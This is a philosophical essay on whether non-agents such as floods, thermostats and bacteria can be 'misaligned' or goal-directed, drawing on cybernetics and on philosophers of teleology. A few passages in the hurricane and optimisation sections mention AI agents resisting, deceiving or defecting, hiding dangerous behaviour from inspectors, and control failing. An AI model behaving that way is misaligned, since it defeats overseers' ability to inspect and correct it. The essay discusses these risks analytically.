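If the flood is misaligned because it drowned people, "misaligned" seems to mean only "harmful". The participant who defended the word partly conceded this by saying that, in most contexts, it is a tautology that a dangerous non-agent is misaligned. A tautology is true by definition, so this one teaches us nothing about rivers. Calling both research and a superintelligence misaligned also doesn't show that they are dangerous in the same way, because that would require a shared cause of the danger. The river also lacks the features that were supposed to make research dangerous, since its workings are fairly well understood and it does not keep acquiring new abilities.

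The best reply starts from a qualification in the same remark, that the danger depends on whom the thing is dangerous to. "Misaligned in effect" relates outcomes to a particular valuer, meaning someone who prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose a spring flood fills a town's shops with mud, leaves fresh silt on a farm downstream and tops up a marsh where somebody likes to watch herons. The flood is misaligned in effect with the shopkeepers' values but not with the farmer's or the birdwatcher's. Asking whether it is misaligned without saying with whom is like asking whether a town is to the north without saying of where. Each ranking of outcomes explicitly belongs to a person, so nobody has to invent one for the river the way they did for the ball in the valley.

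This gives "misaligned" a meaning, but "harmful" also describes a relation, since chocolate is harmful to dogs but not to their owners. "Misaligned in effect" adds something because people value things beyond their own welfare. If a flood uproots an old oak in an uninhabited valley, the outcome conflicts with the values of a person on another continent who cared about that tree, even if they never hear of it and are no worse off.

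The phrase also doesn't specify what to compare the outcome with. Suppose a river gives a town's residents drinking water and barge transport worth £2 million a year, and each flood costs them £60 million. If the river floods once every 50 years, they gain £100 million between floods and lose £60 million, so they are better off than they would be without it. If it floods every 20 years, they gain only £40 million between floods, so they are worse off. Each flood conflicts with their values in both cases, but the river as a whole does so only in the second.

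A flooding river can therefore be called "misaligned in effect," though "bad for the town" will usually do just as well. Calling it simply "misaligned" creates expectations that fit things with aims but are false of water.

### A higher levee and a better lock

Suppose that a town sits behind a levee, an earth bank beside the river, that is 4 metres high. The river rises above 4 metres in about one year in 20. Suppose also that each additional metre of water is five times rarer. If the levee is h metres high, with h at least 4, the chance of a flood in any one year is

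p = 0.05 × 5^−(h − 4)

Adding a metre to the levee therefore cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1%, and a second metre would cut it to 0.2%. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰, where p is the yearly chance. The first extra metre reduces this from about 79% to about 26%.

Real estimates are less certain, because past records may be a poor guide if the climate is changing, and earth banks can give way before the water reaches the top. But none of this uncertainty is about how the river will respond when its usual route is blocked. If someone maintains the extra metre of earth, it will be as useful in its thirtieth year as in its first.

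Now consider a house near the river with a 5% yearly chance of a burglary. In the past, four out of five burglars in the area have come in by the front door and the rest through a window. The owner fits a lock that no burglar can open. By the reasoning that worked for the levee, the chance should fall from 5% to 1%. But burglars don't come for the door. They want what is in the house, and some of those who find that they can't open the door will go round to the window. If a share s of them get in that way, the yearly chance is

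p = 0.01 + 0.04s

If all the burglars stopped by the lock give up, the chance of a break-in is the expected 1%. If half of them succeed at the window, it is 3%, and if all of them do, the lock hasn't reduced the chance at all. The owner can't estimate s, the share who succeed at the window, from burglary records that predate the lock, because none of those burglars had faced it. The owner has to consider what burglars want, what they know about the house and how much trouble they will take, which means adopting what Dennett calls the intentional stance.

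If the town's builders leave ten metres of the levee at the old height, the river will come in there, and the yearly chance of a flood will still be 5%. The town's engineer therefore has to look for low stretches, just as a householder has to check the windows against burglars. But the water presses on the whole length of the levee at once, and it comes over the lowest part because that part is lowest. Once the builders raise those ten metres, the chance falls to 1%, whereas a burglar who finds bars on the window may try the skylight or come back later in disguise.

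Confusing the two senses of "misaligned" therefore leads to mistakes in both directions. A householder who thinks of burglars as being like a flood will buy the lock, count on the 1% and leave the window as it is. A council that thinks of the river as being like a burglar may decide that a levee is pointless because the river would only find another way in, or may waste money keeping the levee's plans secret.

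### When the water goes somewhere else

Floods do resemble burglars in one way. A levee that keeps water out of one place can send it to another, much as a lock on one house can send a burglar next door.

Suppose a big flood brings 2,000 cubic metres of water a second down the valley. Before the town had its levee, 300 of these spilled over the streets and surrounding fields, and the other 1,700 continued to a village downstream, where the banks can carry 1,800. With the levee, nothing spills at the town. If we ignore smaller inflows and changes in timing, the full 2,000 now reaches the village, 200 more than its banks can carry. The villagers might understandably, but mistakenly, think the river was trying to reach them.

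Before anyone built the levee, an engineer could have calculated the flood in the village from the amount of water and the size of the channel, without assuming that the river had a goal. The extra 300 cubic metres a second will arrive whether the village is rich, poor or deserted, and if the villagers move to a hill, the water won't change course to reach them. By contrast, a burglar who can't get into one house will choose another that seems to have something worth stealing. If the burglar knows that the owners have moved their jewellery to a relative's flat, the burglar may go there instead.

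If a harm turns up in a new place after someone has blocked it, that is weak evidence of an aim. It is better evidence if the harm got there by a detour that makes sense only in view of what was at the end. A burglar will make such a detour, climbing a wall to get at jewellery. Water runs to low ground, but in a closed valley it stays behind the ridge even if there is lower ground on the other side.

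The diverted flood is still serious for the village, so it is useful to have a term for effects that requires us to say whose standards we are using. The levee made the river's behaviour better by the town's standards and worse by the village's. The 1% figure is correct for the town but doesn't describe the valley as a whole.

The villagers, unlike the river, may well react. They could raise their own banks, or cut a hole in the town's levee one night while the water is high. In that case the town faces an opponent that looks for the gap, and its engineer must guess what the villagers know and how desperate they are.

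### Indifference with a goal and without one

A system can pursue a goal that harms people without being hostile to them. Suppose a mine upstream floods a village by pumping water out of its pit. The mine's owners have nothing against the villagers and may never have thought about them. If the villagers block the drainage channel, the owners will dig another, because they want a dry pit. If the villagers put their houses on stilts instead, the owners will do nothing, because the pit still drains. An army flooding the village to drown its people would have to counter the stilts as well.

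The mine's owners are indifferent to the village, but they are misaligned in aim because pursuing their goal conflicts with what the villagers value. Their goal makes them keep trying to overcome any defence that obstructs it, whereas hostile owners would keep trying to overcome any defence that protected the village. A natural flood does neither, so calling both the owners and the river "indifferent" hides a difference between them.

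Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them until one killed and ate him. Herzog accuses Treadwell of not taking seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith (2024) borrows this phrase in *Deep atheism and AI risk* to describe an attitude he finds among people who worry about AI, and especially in Yudkowsky's writings. He calls this attitude deep atheism, by which he means a fundamental mistrust of both Nature and bare intelligence.

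Ordinary atheism, which Carlsmith calls shallow, denies that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God exists. A deep atheist also stops trusting other things that people rely on as they might rely on God, such as traditions, teachers and their own parents. In the essay that follows, Carlsmith describes how Scott Alexander's writing extends this mistrust to evolution and free markets.

Natural disasters are hard for believers to reconcile with God's goodness. One traditional defence is that human freedom led to evil, but this does not seem to cover a deer that burned to death in a forest fire millions of years ago. As Carlsmith understands them, C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart blame demons, free beings who fell as humans did, for the flaws in creation that people and animals did not cause.

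If a demon was behind the forest fire, then the fire, or at least the demon, was misaligned in aim. If there are no demons, the fire was misaligned only in effect. The same number of deer died either way, but the explanation changes what a forester should expect from a firebreak, because a demon could light another fire on the far side.

Carlsmith's examples of Nature's cruelty include wasp larvae that eat their way out of living caterpillars and old elephants that starve once their last teeth have fallen out. These are good evidence that nobody is looking after caterpillars and elephants, but no evidence that anything is against them. If nature is indifferent, we should expect a mixture of good and bad, which is what rivers bring to the people who live beside them. If rivers were hostile, we would expect otherwise similar rivers to flood more often where there was more to destroy. Floods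 do hit many crowded places, but this is largely because people like to build on flat, fertile land near water.

"Mistrust" is less clearly the right word for the attitude that an indifferent river deserves. Someone who mistrusts a salesman suspects that he is hiding something, but mistrusting a river can only mean not counting on it to spare you. The bear that ate Treadwell falls somewhere between the two. It was indifferent to Treadwell's affection but wanted a meal, and a fence high enough to stop a flood might not stop a hungry bear.

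We also can't tell how much to worry about something from its indifference alone. Carlsmith distinguishes admitting that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows, which any honest inquirer has to do, from claiming that a particular thing can't be trusted, which needs its own evidence. He cites Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses up resources and that the bare possibility of danger doesn't justify using them. A town can trust a river with a hundred years of good records to some extent, because the river, though indifferent to the town, is regular enough to plan around.

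The mistrust can also go too far in practice. Carlsmith warns that people who can't trust anything outside their control will easily come to want control of everything, and he cites Alexander's wish for a "Gardener over the entire universe" as an example. In a river valley, that would mean putting the whole river in a concrete pipe and destroying the herons' habitat.

### Hurricanes, nations and bears

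*You Can't Align a Hurricane*, an essay on AI safety, sides with the participant who would not call a non-agent misaligned. It compares hurricanes with nations. A government can make an agreement with a powerful neighbour, hold the neighbour responsible for breaking it and adjust its response to what happens next. The essay uses "alignment" to mean this kind of coordination, not obedience. A government can also track a hurricane, build walls and move people out of the way, but nobody can align the hurricane, because it can't recognise a rule or choose to do something else.

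This is right about agreements, but there are other ways to bring outcomes into line with what people value. The town could dig a spillway, a channel that takes off high water, and lead it to the farmer who wants the silt. The shopkeepers and the farmer would both be happier with the river, without any agreement on its part. In this sense, people have in effect been aligning rivers since they began digging ditches.

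The contrast also leaves out everything between a hurricane and a nation. A bear wants things, but nobody can hold it to a treaty, because responding to reasons is a much stronger condition than having a goal. People who camp in bear country lock up their food and expect the bear to try to open the container. They rely on a physical barrier, as they would against a flood, but they predict what the bear will do from what it wants, as they would with a burglar.

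The essay also argues that control becomes more brittle and takes more resources as the controlled system grows more powerful, and that when control fails, only blunt measures such as shutting the system down are left. Agents, in its view, bring political dangers such as resistance, deception and defection, but at least leave room for negotiation. This seems to understate the danger from agents, which can hide dangerous behavior from inspectors in a way a river can't. Negotiation works when an agent keeps its bargains or others can punish it for breaking them, and neither might be true of an agent far stronger than the people negotiating with it.

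If a thing looks for the gap because it has goals, one might hope to build powerful systems without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes such an AI, trained to explain human behaviour scientifically, whereas present systems learn to imitate it. It could serve as a guardrail that detects dangerous actions by other AI systems. The proposal develops the suggestion, made in the exchange about research, that a doubtful agent can be made safer by making it less of an agent.

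A river in flood shows that a thing can be dangerous without having goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a builder who has taken every precaution and whose system is about as far from an agent with bad goals as it could reasonably be. The essay attributes the danger to strong optimisation, which can take the form of agency. SJ_Beard was not fully persuaded, arguing that pure optimisation is rare in large systems and that those which attempt it tend to collapse. But Beard agreed that very strong optimisers, if built, might doom people whether or not the systems were agents. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single human or machine agency causing it.

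### Uranium as a kicking mule

Thinking of a dangerous thing as an agent can be useful even when it plainly isn't one. According to SJ_Beard, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, because otherwise they tended to become complacent. Beard gives no source for the story, so it may be embellished, but the advice makes sense either way.

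Enriched uranium is dangerous because enough of it in one place forms a critical mass, in which a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going. Uranium can't search for ways to reach critical mass, but workers who imagine that it wants to will look at each shelf and container and ask how the pieces could end up too close together. In the same way, an inspector who pretends that the river is looking for a way into town will walk the whole length of the levee, and is more likely to find the ten metres that somebody forgot to raise.

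Pretending that the uranium has goals becomes misleading when estimating how much a precaution will achieve. If the workers move the containers further apart, an accident becomes less likely, and the uranium does nothing to close the distance. A mule that is trying to kick you, however, may turn round if it can't reach you from where it is standing.

Beard accepts that the same habit of thought can help people imagine how AI systems might go wrong, but sees a difference. What people said about uranium didn't affect the uranium or distort their scientific understanding of it, whereas what they say about AI could affect the systems and distort people's understanding of them. Descriptions of AI systems as goal-directed may end up in the systems' training data, and developers may design training methods on that assumption and so help make it true. Beard also worries that people who model the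 future only in these terms will overlook other ways it could go. This is only a possibility, and Beard admits to having no alternative proposal yet. It still limits the comparison with floods, because talk of an angry river can lead a council to build the wrong thing but can't give the river goals.

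## A thermostat and goals as feedback

If someone opens a window in January, a thermostat runs the heating for longer. A river is far more complex, but it does nothing to get past a levee.

Many wall thermostats use a strip of two bonded metals as a sensor. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends by an amount that depends on the air temperature. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact nearer to the strip or further away, and the contact's position is the set point, here 20 degrees. As the room cools, the strip bends towards the contact until they touch, which switches the heater on. The heater warms the room, which warms the strip until it bends away from the contact and switches the heater off. The room then loses heat through its walls until the strip touches the contact again.

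Most thermostats leave a margin, so that the heater doesn't flick on and off all day. Suppose that this one starts the heater at 19 degrees and stops it at 21. Suppose also that the heater adds 4 degrees an hour, and that the room loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors every hour. The room's temperature T then changes at the rate

dT/dt = 4u − 0.1(T − T_out)

where u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. If it is 5 degrees outside, a room near 20 loses 1.5 degrees an hour. It cools from 21 to 19 in about 80 minutes, and the heater takes about 48 minutes to warm it up again. If the weather turns and it is −5 outside, the room loses 2.5 degrees an hour, and the two times swap over. The heater now runs for about 62% of the time instead of 38%, and the room is still between 19 and 21, although nobody has touched the dial.

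A heater on a timer, unlike one controlled by a thermostat, runs for a fixed share of the time whatever happens. If that share is 37.5%, the room averages 20 degrees when it is 5 outside. The room returns to 20 after someone airs it, much as a ball in a valley rolls back after a push. But when it is −5 outside, the room settles at 10, just as tilting the valley changes where the ball comes to rest. A thermostat makes up for such changes in the surroundings because it runs the heater according to the gap between the actual temperature and the set point.

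The energy for the correction also comes from a different place. The ball rolls back using energy from whoever pushed it uphill, whereas the cold air from the window supplies none of the energy that warms the room. That energy comes from the heater's own supply, and the strip only controls when it flows. Unlike the ball and its slope, the strip and heater are connected by a wire that can be cut. The strip would then still bend and the heater would still work, but the room's temperature would drift with the weather.

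The thermostat has limits. If it is colder than −20 outside, this heater runs all day and the room never reaches 20. The thermostat also can't cool the room. When the room is too warm, it stops the heater and the room cools by itself, as a cup of coffee does.

### Torpedoes, snakes and a spilled glass

Such devices are much older than any theory of them. In *The Things We Do*, Cziko describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a constant water level in one vessel and maintained it with a mechanism much like the one in a modern toilet cistern. The theory came out of the Second World War. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

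*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by the physiologist Rosenblueth with Wiener and Bigelow (1943), proposed a single classification for the behaviour of animals and machines. It defined behaviour as any change in a thing in relation to its surroundings, whatever the thing is made of. In *active* behaviour, the thing itself supplies the energy it puts out, though it may have stored that energy earlier. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy the bird controls remains outside it, in the air. A ball rolling into a valley would presumably also be passive, so the question of its purpose would not arise.

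"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose in this sense. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands do not move towards any particular final position. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is itself purposeful.

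Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this was vague. They based the idea on voluntary action, in which a person decides to bring a glass of water to the mouth but not which muscles to contract. They made it more precise using *negative feedback*, which opposes a thing's margin of error, the difference between its present state and the goal. Positive feedback, as in an amplifier that returns part of its output to its input, adds to what is already happening. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. Their definition avoids this problem, since the heater starts because the room is cold now.

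"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before a signal from the eyes could correct it. It also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two claims seem compatible, because the signals from the goal are required only "at some time", and the snake presumably sees the frog before it strikes. Feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well as the target's. A thermostat, like the amoeba, does not predict, since it responds only to the present temperature.

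Feedback does not guarantee success. Suppose that a machine steers towards a light, and that each correction is g times its current error. Then

new error = (1 − g) × old error

If g is 0.5, the error halves with each correction. If g is 2.5, an error of 1 degree to the left becomes 1.5 to the right, then 2.25 to the left, and the swings keep growing until the machine misses the light. The paper compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The patient was trying to drink, so an account of goals has to allow for goals that are never achieved.

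### Nagel's three conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a test for goal-directedness that did not require knowing a system's mechanism. A system's behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if the system makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Tugby's *Teleology* sets out the formal version, which assigns a variable to each part of the system that affects the goal state. In a goal-directed system, if one variable changes by enough that the system would leave its goal state were the others to stay the same, the others change so as to keep or restore that state. With a thermostat, opening a window increases heat loss, and the heater runs longer to make up for it.

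A ball in a bowl and a pendulum in a gust of wind also pass, since both return to their lowest point from many positions and after many kinds of push. Nagel did not want to count them, so he added a condition of *independence*. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. When a pendulum of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force pulling it back is mg sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity. The angle determines the force, so the two aren't independent. The ball's position likewise determines the force on it. But a room can be at 15 degrees with the heater on or off, as cutting the heater's wire shows. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible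 with any engine speed.

An obvious difficulty is that in a working thermostat the wire is not cut, so the heater's output does depend on the temperature. Nagel answered that one should ignore any dependence the system itself creates. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that if the marble's bowl is smashed, pushing the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back, so the marble's return also depended on how someone had put the system together. Bedau uses pendulums as counterexamples to most other readings of the condition. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, so two independent variables govern it. Another has a steel bob above a magnet, so two independent forces bring it back. Neither seems any more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. Requiring the forces to be coordinated doesn't help either, because this rules out a standard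 biological example. The kidneys and muscles keep the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90%, but each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

Bedau is right that counting variables won't distinguish the thermostat from the pendulum. The better repair, which Tugby also describes, is to return to the 1943 requirement of a feedback mechanism, with something like a detector and a loop from output to input. None of Bedau's pendulums has a part that measures how far the bob has strayed and adjusts the magnet accordingly. The drawback is that we have to look inside the system, which Nagel had hoped to avoid.

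### Taylor's charge that too much has a purpose

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, even a still object "behaves" when the things around it move. Taylor also used the pendulum as a counterexample.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, but they seem to have accepted that their account counts a wide range of things as goal-directed. According to Tugby, their examples now included a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Seven years earlier they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their model of purposelessness, so adding a little weight to one side was apparently enough to give it a goal. The compass is harder to reconcile with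 their earlier scheme, because its needle has no energy supply of its own and should count as passive.

Nagel and others allowed that directedness comes in degrees, depending on the range of disturbances a system can compensate for. The ball could then have a goal to a very small degree and a homing missile to a large one. Nagel was unwilling to go that far, because a term that applies to nearly every process would no longer distinguish anything. This worry seems overstated, since everything has a temperature and it is still useful to know which things are hot. The harder problem is how to count disturbances. A ball in a deep bowl recovers from pushes in every direction, up to some limit of strength, while cutting one wire disables the thermostat. Ranking the thermostat higher requires deciding which disturbances matter, much as counting bits of optimisation required first choosing the list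 of outcomes.

### A cat at an empty mousehole

A cat waiting at a mousehole is plainly trying to catch a mouse, even if the mouse has died. But if a goal is a relation to another object, and feedback consists of signals from that object, then the cat has no goal, because there is no mouse to send signals. This is one of two problems that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1963 using the example of a waiting cat. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) reviews both. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the similar case of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up.

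If the goal object doesn't have to exist, the cat's crouching fits several goals equally well, since a cat might crouch the same way for a mouse or a bird. The natural answer is that the cat is waiting for a mouse if it would pounce when one came out. Scheffler anticipated this answer and pointed out that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not waiting for cream.

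The conditional can also be false when the goal is real. Tugby imagines an owner who offers the cat some salmon just as the mouse appears, so that the cat forgets the mouse. Supposing that the cat's state of mind stays the same for long enough fixes this case, but it doesn't help with a hawk that means to kill its prey but always misjudges the strike and only wounds it. Everything the hawk does, and would do, suggests that wounding is the goal. Adding "unless something gets in the way" makes the claim empty, because even a stone would catch the mouse unless something made it not catch the mouse.

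A thermostat's goal is easier to identify. Even if the boiler has been broken all winter and the room has never been near 20 degrees, the strip is still pressed against the contact and the dial is still at 20, so anyone who takes off the cover can see what temperature the device is set to produce. Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes in biology may have something similar in common, in that the system compares an inner state representing the goal with its actual state, and changes its actual state. In the cat, the inner state would be something in the brain that concerns mice and not cream. Okasha isn't sure that the idea extends to a tadpole growing into a frog. If goal-directed processes turn out to share no inner mechanism, Okasha thinks we should conclude that people project goals onto processes that only seem purposeful to them.

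Tugby doubts that very simple systems literally contain representations, and explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real, irreducible property that explains what a system would do in other circumstances. The doubt is reasonable, since "represents" is a strong word for the position of a thermostat's electrical contact. But turning the dial changes the temperature at which the heater stops, and this is enough to identify a goal even when the room never reaches that temperature.

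A thermostat's behavior may not be enough to identify a single goal. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn against putting the control on a radiator, because it will "think" the whole room is hot and leave the bed too cold. The control therefore regulates the temperature where it lies, not the temperature of the bed, though on a normal night nobody could tell the difference. Similarly, a wall thermostat with an ice pack against it will overheat the room, and if someone holds its bimetallic strip away from the contact, the heater will stay off while the room freezes. Each test moves the apparent goal from the temperature of the room to that of the air around the sensor, and then to the position of the strip. We call the room's temperature the goal because people live in the room.

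### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was willing to attribute beliefs as well as goals to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that saying a machine believes something is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He held that attributing beliefs to thermostats is legitimate, though not needed, and admitted he said so partly to provoke.

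McCarthy's thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to our language. To limit such claims, McCarthy preferred the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a thing does, so a stone that never changes or acts gets none. A car is more complex than a thermostat but much harder to credit with beliefs, so complexity is not the test. McCarthy later compared the thermostat to the number one, which makes the stone zero. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count single things, but a theory of numbers that left out one would be a poor theory.

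Talking this way is useful partly because thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms can be described with the same three beliefs. It can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. McCarthy would say that a thermostat whose wires have been cut still knows the room is cold, because saying so may help whoever has to fix it.

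However, the plumber could just as well say "the sensor reads cold." Dennett excluded his lectern because talk of its beliefs predicted nothing new, and such talk adds little for a single thermostat whose wiring diagram is known. McCarthy's argument gives the word "belief" a clear and modest meaning for thermostats, but it doesn't show that a thermostat contains anything more than the control loop.

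### A thermostat that nobody made

A common reply is that the goal belongs to the householder, not the thermostat. The householder wants the room at 20 degrees and uses the device to keep it there. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make a similar argument about function. A user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, as with a hammer, whereas the parts of an organism have theirs because they help to maintain the organism. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, so we cannot tell from a system's stability whose standards apply.

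*The Things We Do* quotes an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a car chases a man down a road, steered by either a driver or mechanical sensors and controls. In both cases, the man should expect the car to turn when he turns. Only a driver might listen if he pleaded, but he should dodge the car the same way whether or not its goal is borrowed.

The designer's wishes are not enough to give a device its goal. Suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees, but an electrician connects it the wrong way round, so it runs the heater when the room is too warm and stops it when the room is too cold. The thermostat then drives the room away from 20 degrees, even though everyone involved wanted that temperature.

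A goal-directed system also doesn't seem to need a designer. Suppose that a fire in a derelict workshop fuses a strip of brass to a strip of steel, and the fused strip comes to rest beside a live wire leading to an old heating element in a cupboard. When the cupboard is cold, the strip bends until it touches the wire, and the element comes on. At about 20 degrees, the strip bends away again. This is very unlikely but physically possible. The circuit has a sensor, a set point and a loop, and if someone leaves the cupboard door ajar, the element runs for longer. It passes the feedback test and meets Nagel's conditions just as a living-room thermostat does. Tugby notes that theorists in this tradition can accept this result, because they hold that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it is organised now, not on how it came about.

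Suppose wear shifts the contacts in both devices, so that both now hold 25 degrees. The household thermostat is faulty, because someone set its dial to 20. In the workshop, there is no fact about whether the circuit has developed a fault or has simply started to hold a different temperature. The people in the house supply the standard that makes 25 a mistake, and the reason for describing the goal as a warm room rather than a strip in a certain position. The loop, not the people, supplies the resistance to disturbance. The reply is therefore right that the thermostat borrows its standard of success, but wrong if it means that only the householder is directed at anything.

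Bedau would still object. On Bedau's account, a marble in a bowl is not goal-directed because it has no value to anyone or anything. If the marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, or someone's instrument for testing whether a surface is steady, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though they would move in the same way. The workshop circuit would then have no goal while the building is empty, but might become part of a goal-directed system if mice moved into the warm cupboard and came to depend on it. This is believable as a claim about what the circuit is good for, but odd as a claim about what it is doing, since the current switches on and off at the same temperatures with or without the mice.

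Bedau's objection does draw attention to the fact that neither device is better off at 20 degrees than at any other temperature. If damp in the cupboard is slowly rusting the strip, the circuit will keep holding 20 degrees until the strip snaps. A human body that holds itself at 37 degrees is different, because if the control fails, the body dies, including the mechanism that controls its temperature.

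## A swimming bacterium and goals of one's own

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that lives in the human gut. It finds food with a control system far simpler than the one that holds a body at 37 degrees, but both systems, unlike a thermostat, break down if they fail at their task. A cell that finds no food dies, and its sensors and motors fall apart. Many philosophers think that this, or something close to it, gives the bacterium goals of its own, though they disagree about what makes sugar good for it.

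### Runs, tumbles and a four-second memory

The cell swims by turning about six thin, coiled filaments, each with its own rotary motor. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes two kinds of movement. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards at about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. This *run* lasts about a second on average. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell *tumbles* almost in place for about a tenth of a second, then runs in a new, roughly random direction. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports later measurements on 2,551 cells, with shorter runs (0.64 seconds), longer tumbles (0.19 seconds) and twice the speed, so these figures are only typical values.

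A run lasts longer if the concentration of an attractant, such as the sugar galactose, rises during it. If the concentration falls, the run ends about as soon as it would have anyway, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist". Runs towards the sugar are therefore longer on average, and the cell drifts towards it without ever steering. In Berg's simulation of 100 cells, the drift averaged 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of the swimming speed. At that rate, a cell takes about ten minutes to move a millimetre.

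Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis. It depends on detecting whether the concentration is rising, and comparing the two ends of the cell would not work. A swimming cell meets more molecules at its front than at its back whichever way it goes, so every direction would look like an improvement. *E. coli* compares the present with the recent past instead. Experimenters showed this by fixing cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and giving them a pulse of attractant that lasted a fiftieth of a second. For about a second, the motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise. For the next three seconds it was less likely to, and the two effects were equal in total. If we treat each phase as constant, the signal that lengthens a run is

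signal = (average concentration over the past second) − (average over the three seconds before that)

The signal is zero when the concentration is steady, however much sugar there is. If the concentration rises by 1% of its present value every second, the signal is 2% of that value, because the midpoints of the two periods are two seconds apart.

*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that when attractant binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, an enzyme inside called CheA becomes less active. CheA normally produces the signal for tumbling, so the cell tumbles less. Other enzymes more slowly add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors or remove them, which returns CheA's activity to normal. The number of tags therefore lags a few seconds behind the attractant concentration and serves as the cell's memory of it. According to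 *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, mutants without these enzymes still respond to the concentration over the past second, but they don't compare it with earlier concentrations.

An experimenter can fool the cell, just as an ice pack can fool a thermostat. Berg describes an experiment in which an enzyme steadily produced attractant throughout a solution, so that the concentration rose everywhere at once. Runs in every direction became longer, even though no place was better than any other.

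Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, found that the cell's sensors gain only about a hundredth of a bit of information a second in shallow gradients. The cell would need about a hundred times as much to establish before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. They also derived a limit on how fast a cell could climb a gradient at a given information rate. The limit is proportional to the square root of that rate, so doubling the limit requires four times the information. Real cells climbed at about 66% of the limit.

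This figure is impressive, but it measures success at climbing, which the researchers took to be the goal of chemotaxis. Their attractant was methylaspartate, which *E. coli* detects much as it detects the nutrient aspartate but can't use as food, so the cells were climbing efficiently towards something they couldn't eat. Calling this a mistake is natural, but it requires a standard that we can't get from how the sensors work.

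### What makes sugar good for the cell

Philosophers call such a standard a norm. The householder sets the thermostat's norm, but nobody set the bacterium's. This is the main reason for treating the two differently, since they are much alike by the feedback test alone.

The norm can't come from the sugar itself either. Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, point out that most of what happens right beside a shrimp is irrelevant to it, and that an arrangement of atoms is food only in relation to some organism. A theory of the bacterium's goals has to explain what about *E. coli* makes sugar count as food and swimming toward methylaspartate count as a mistake.

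On the selected-effects view, what a thing is for depends on its past. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version ties this to a history of copying and selection. *E. coli* has its receptors because ancestors with similar receptors reached more food and left more descendants. The receptors are therefore for reaching food, and a cell that climbs towards methylaspartate is failing to do so. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs, because the few that did so are the reason sperm exist now.

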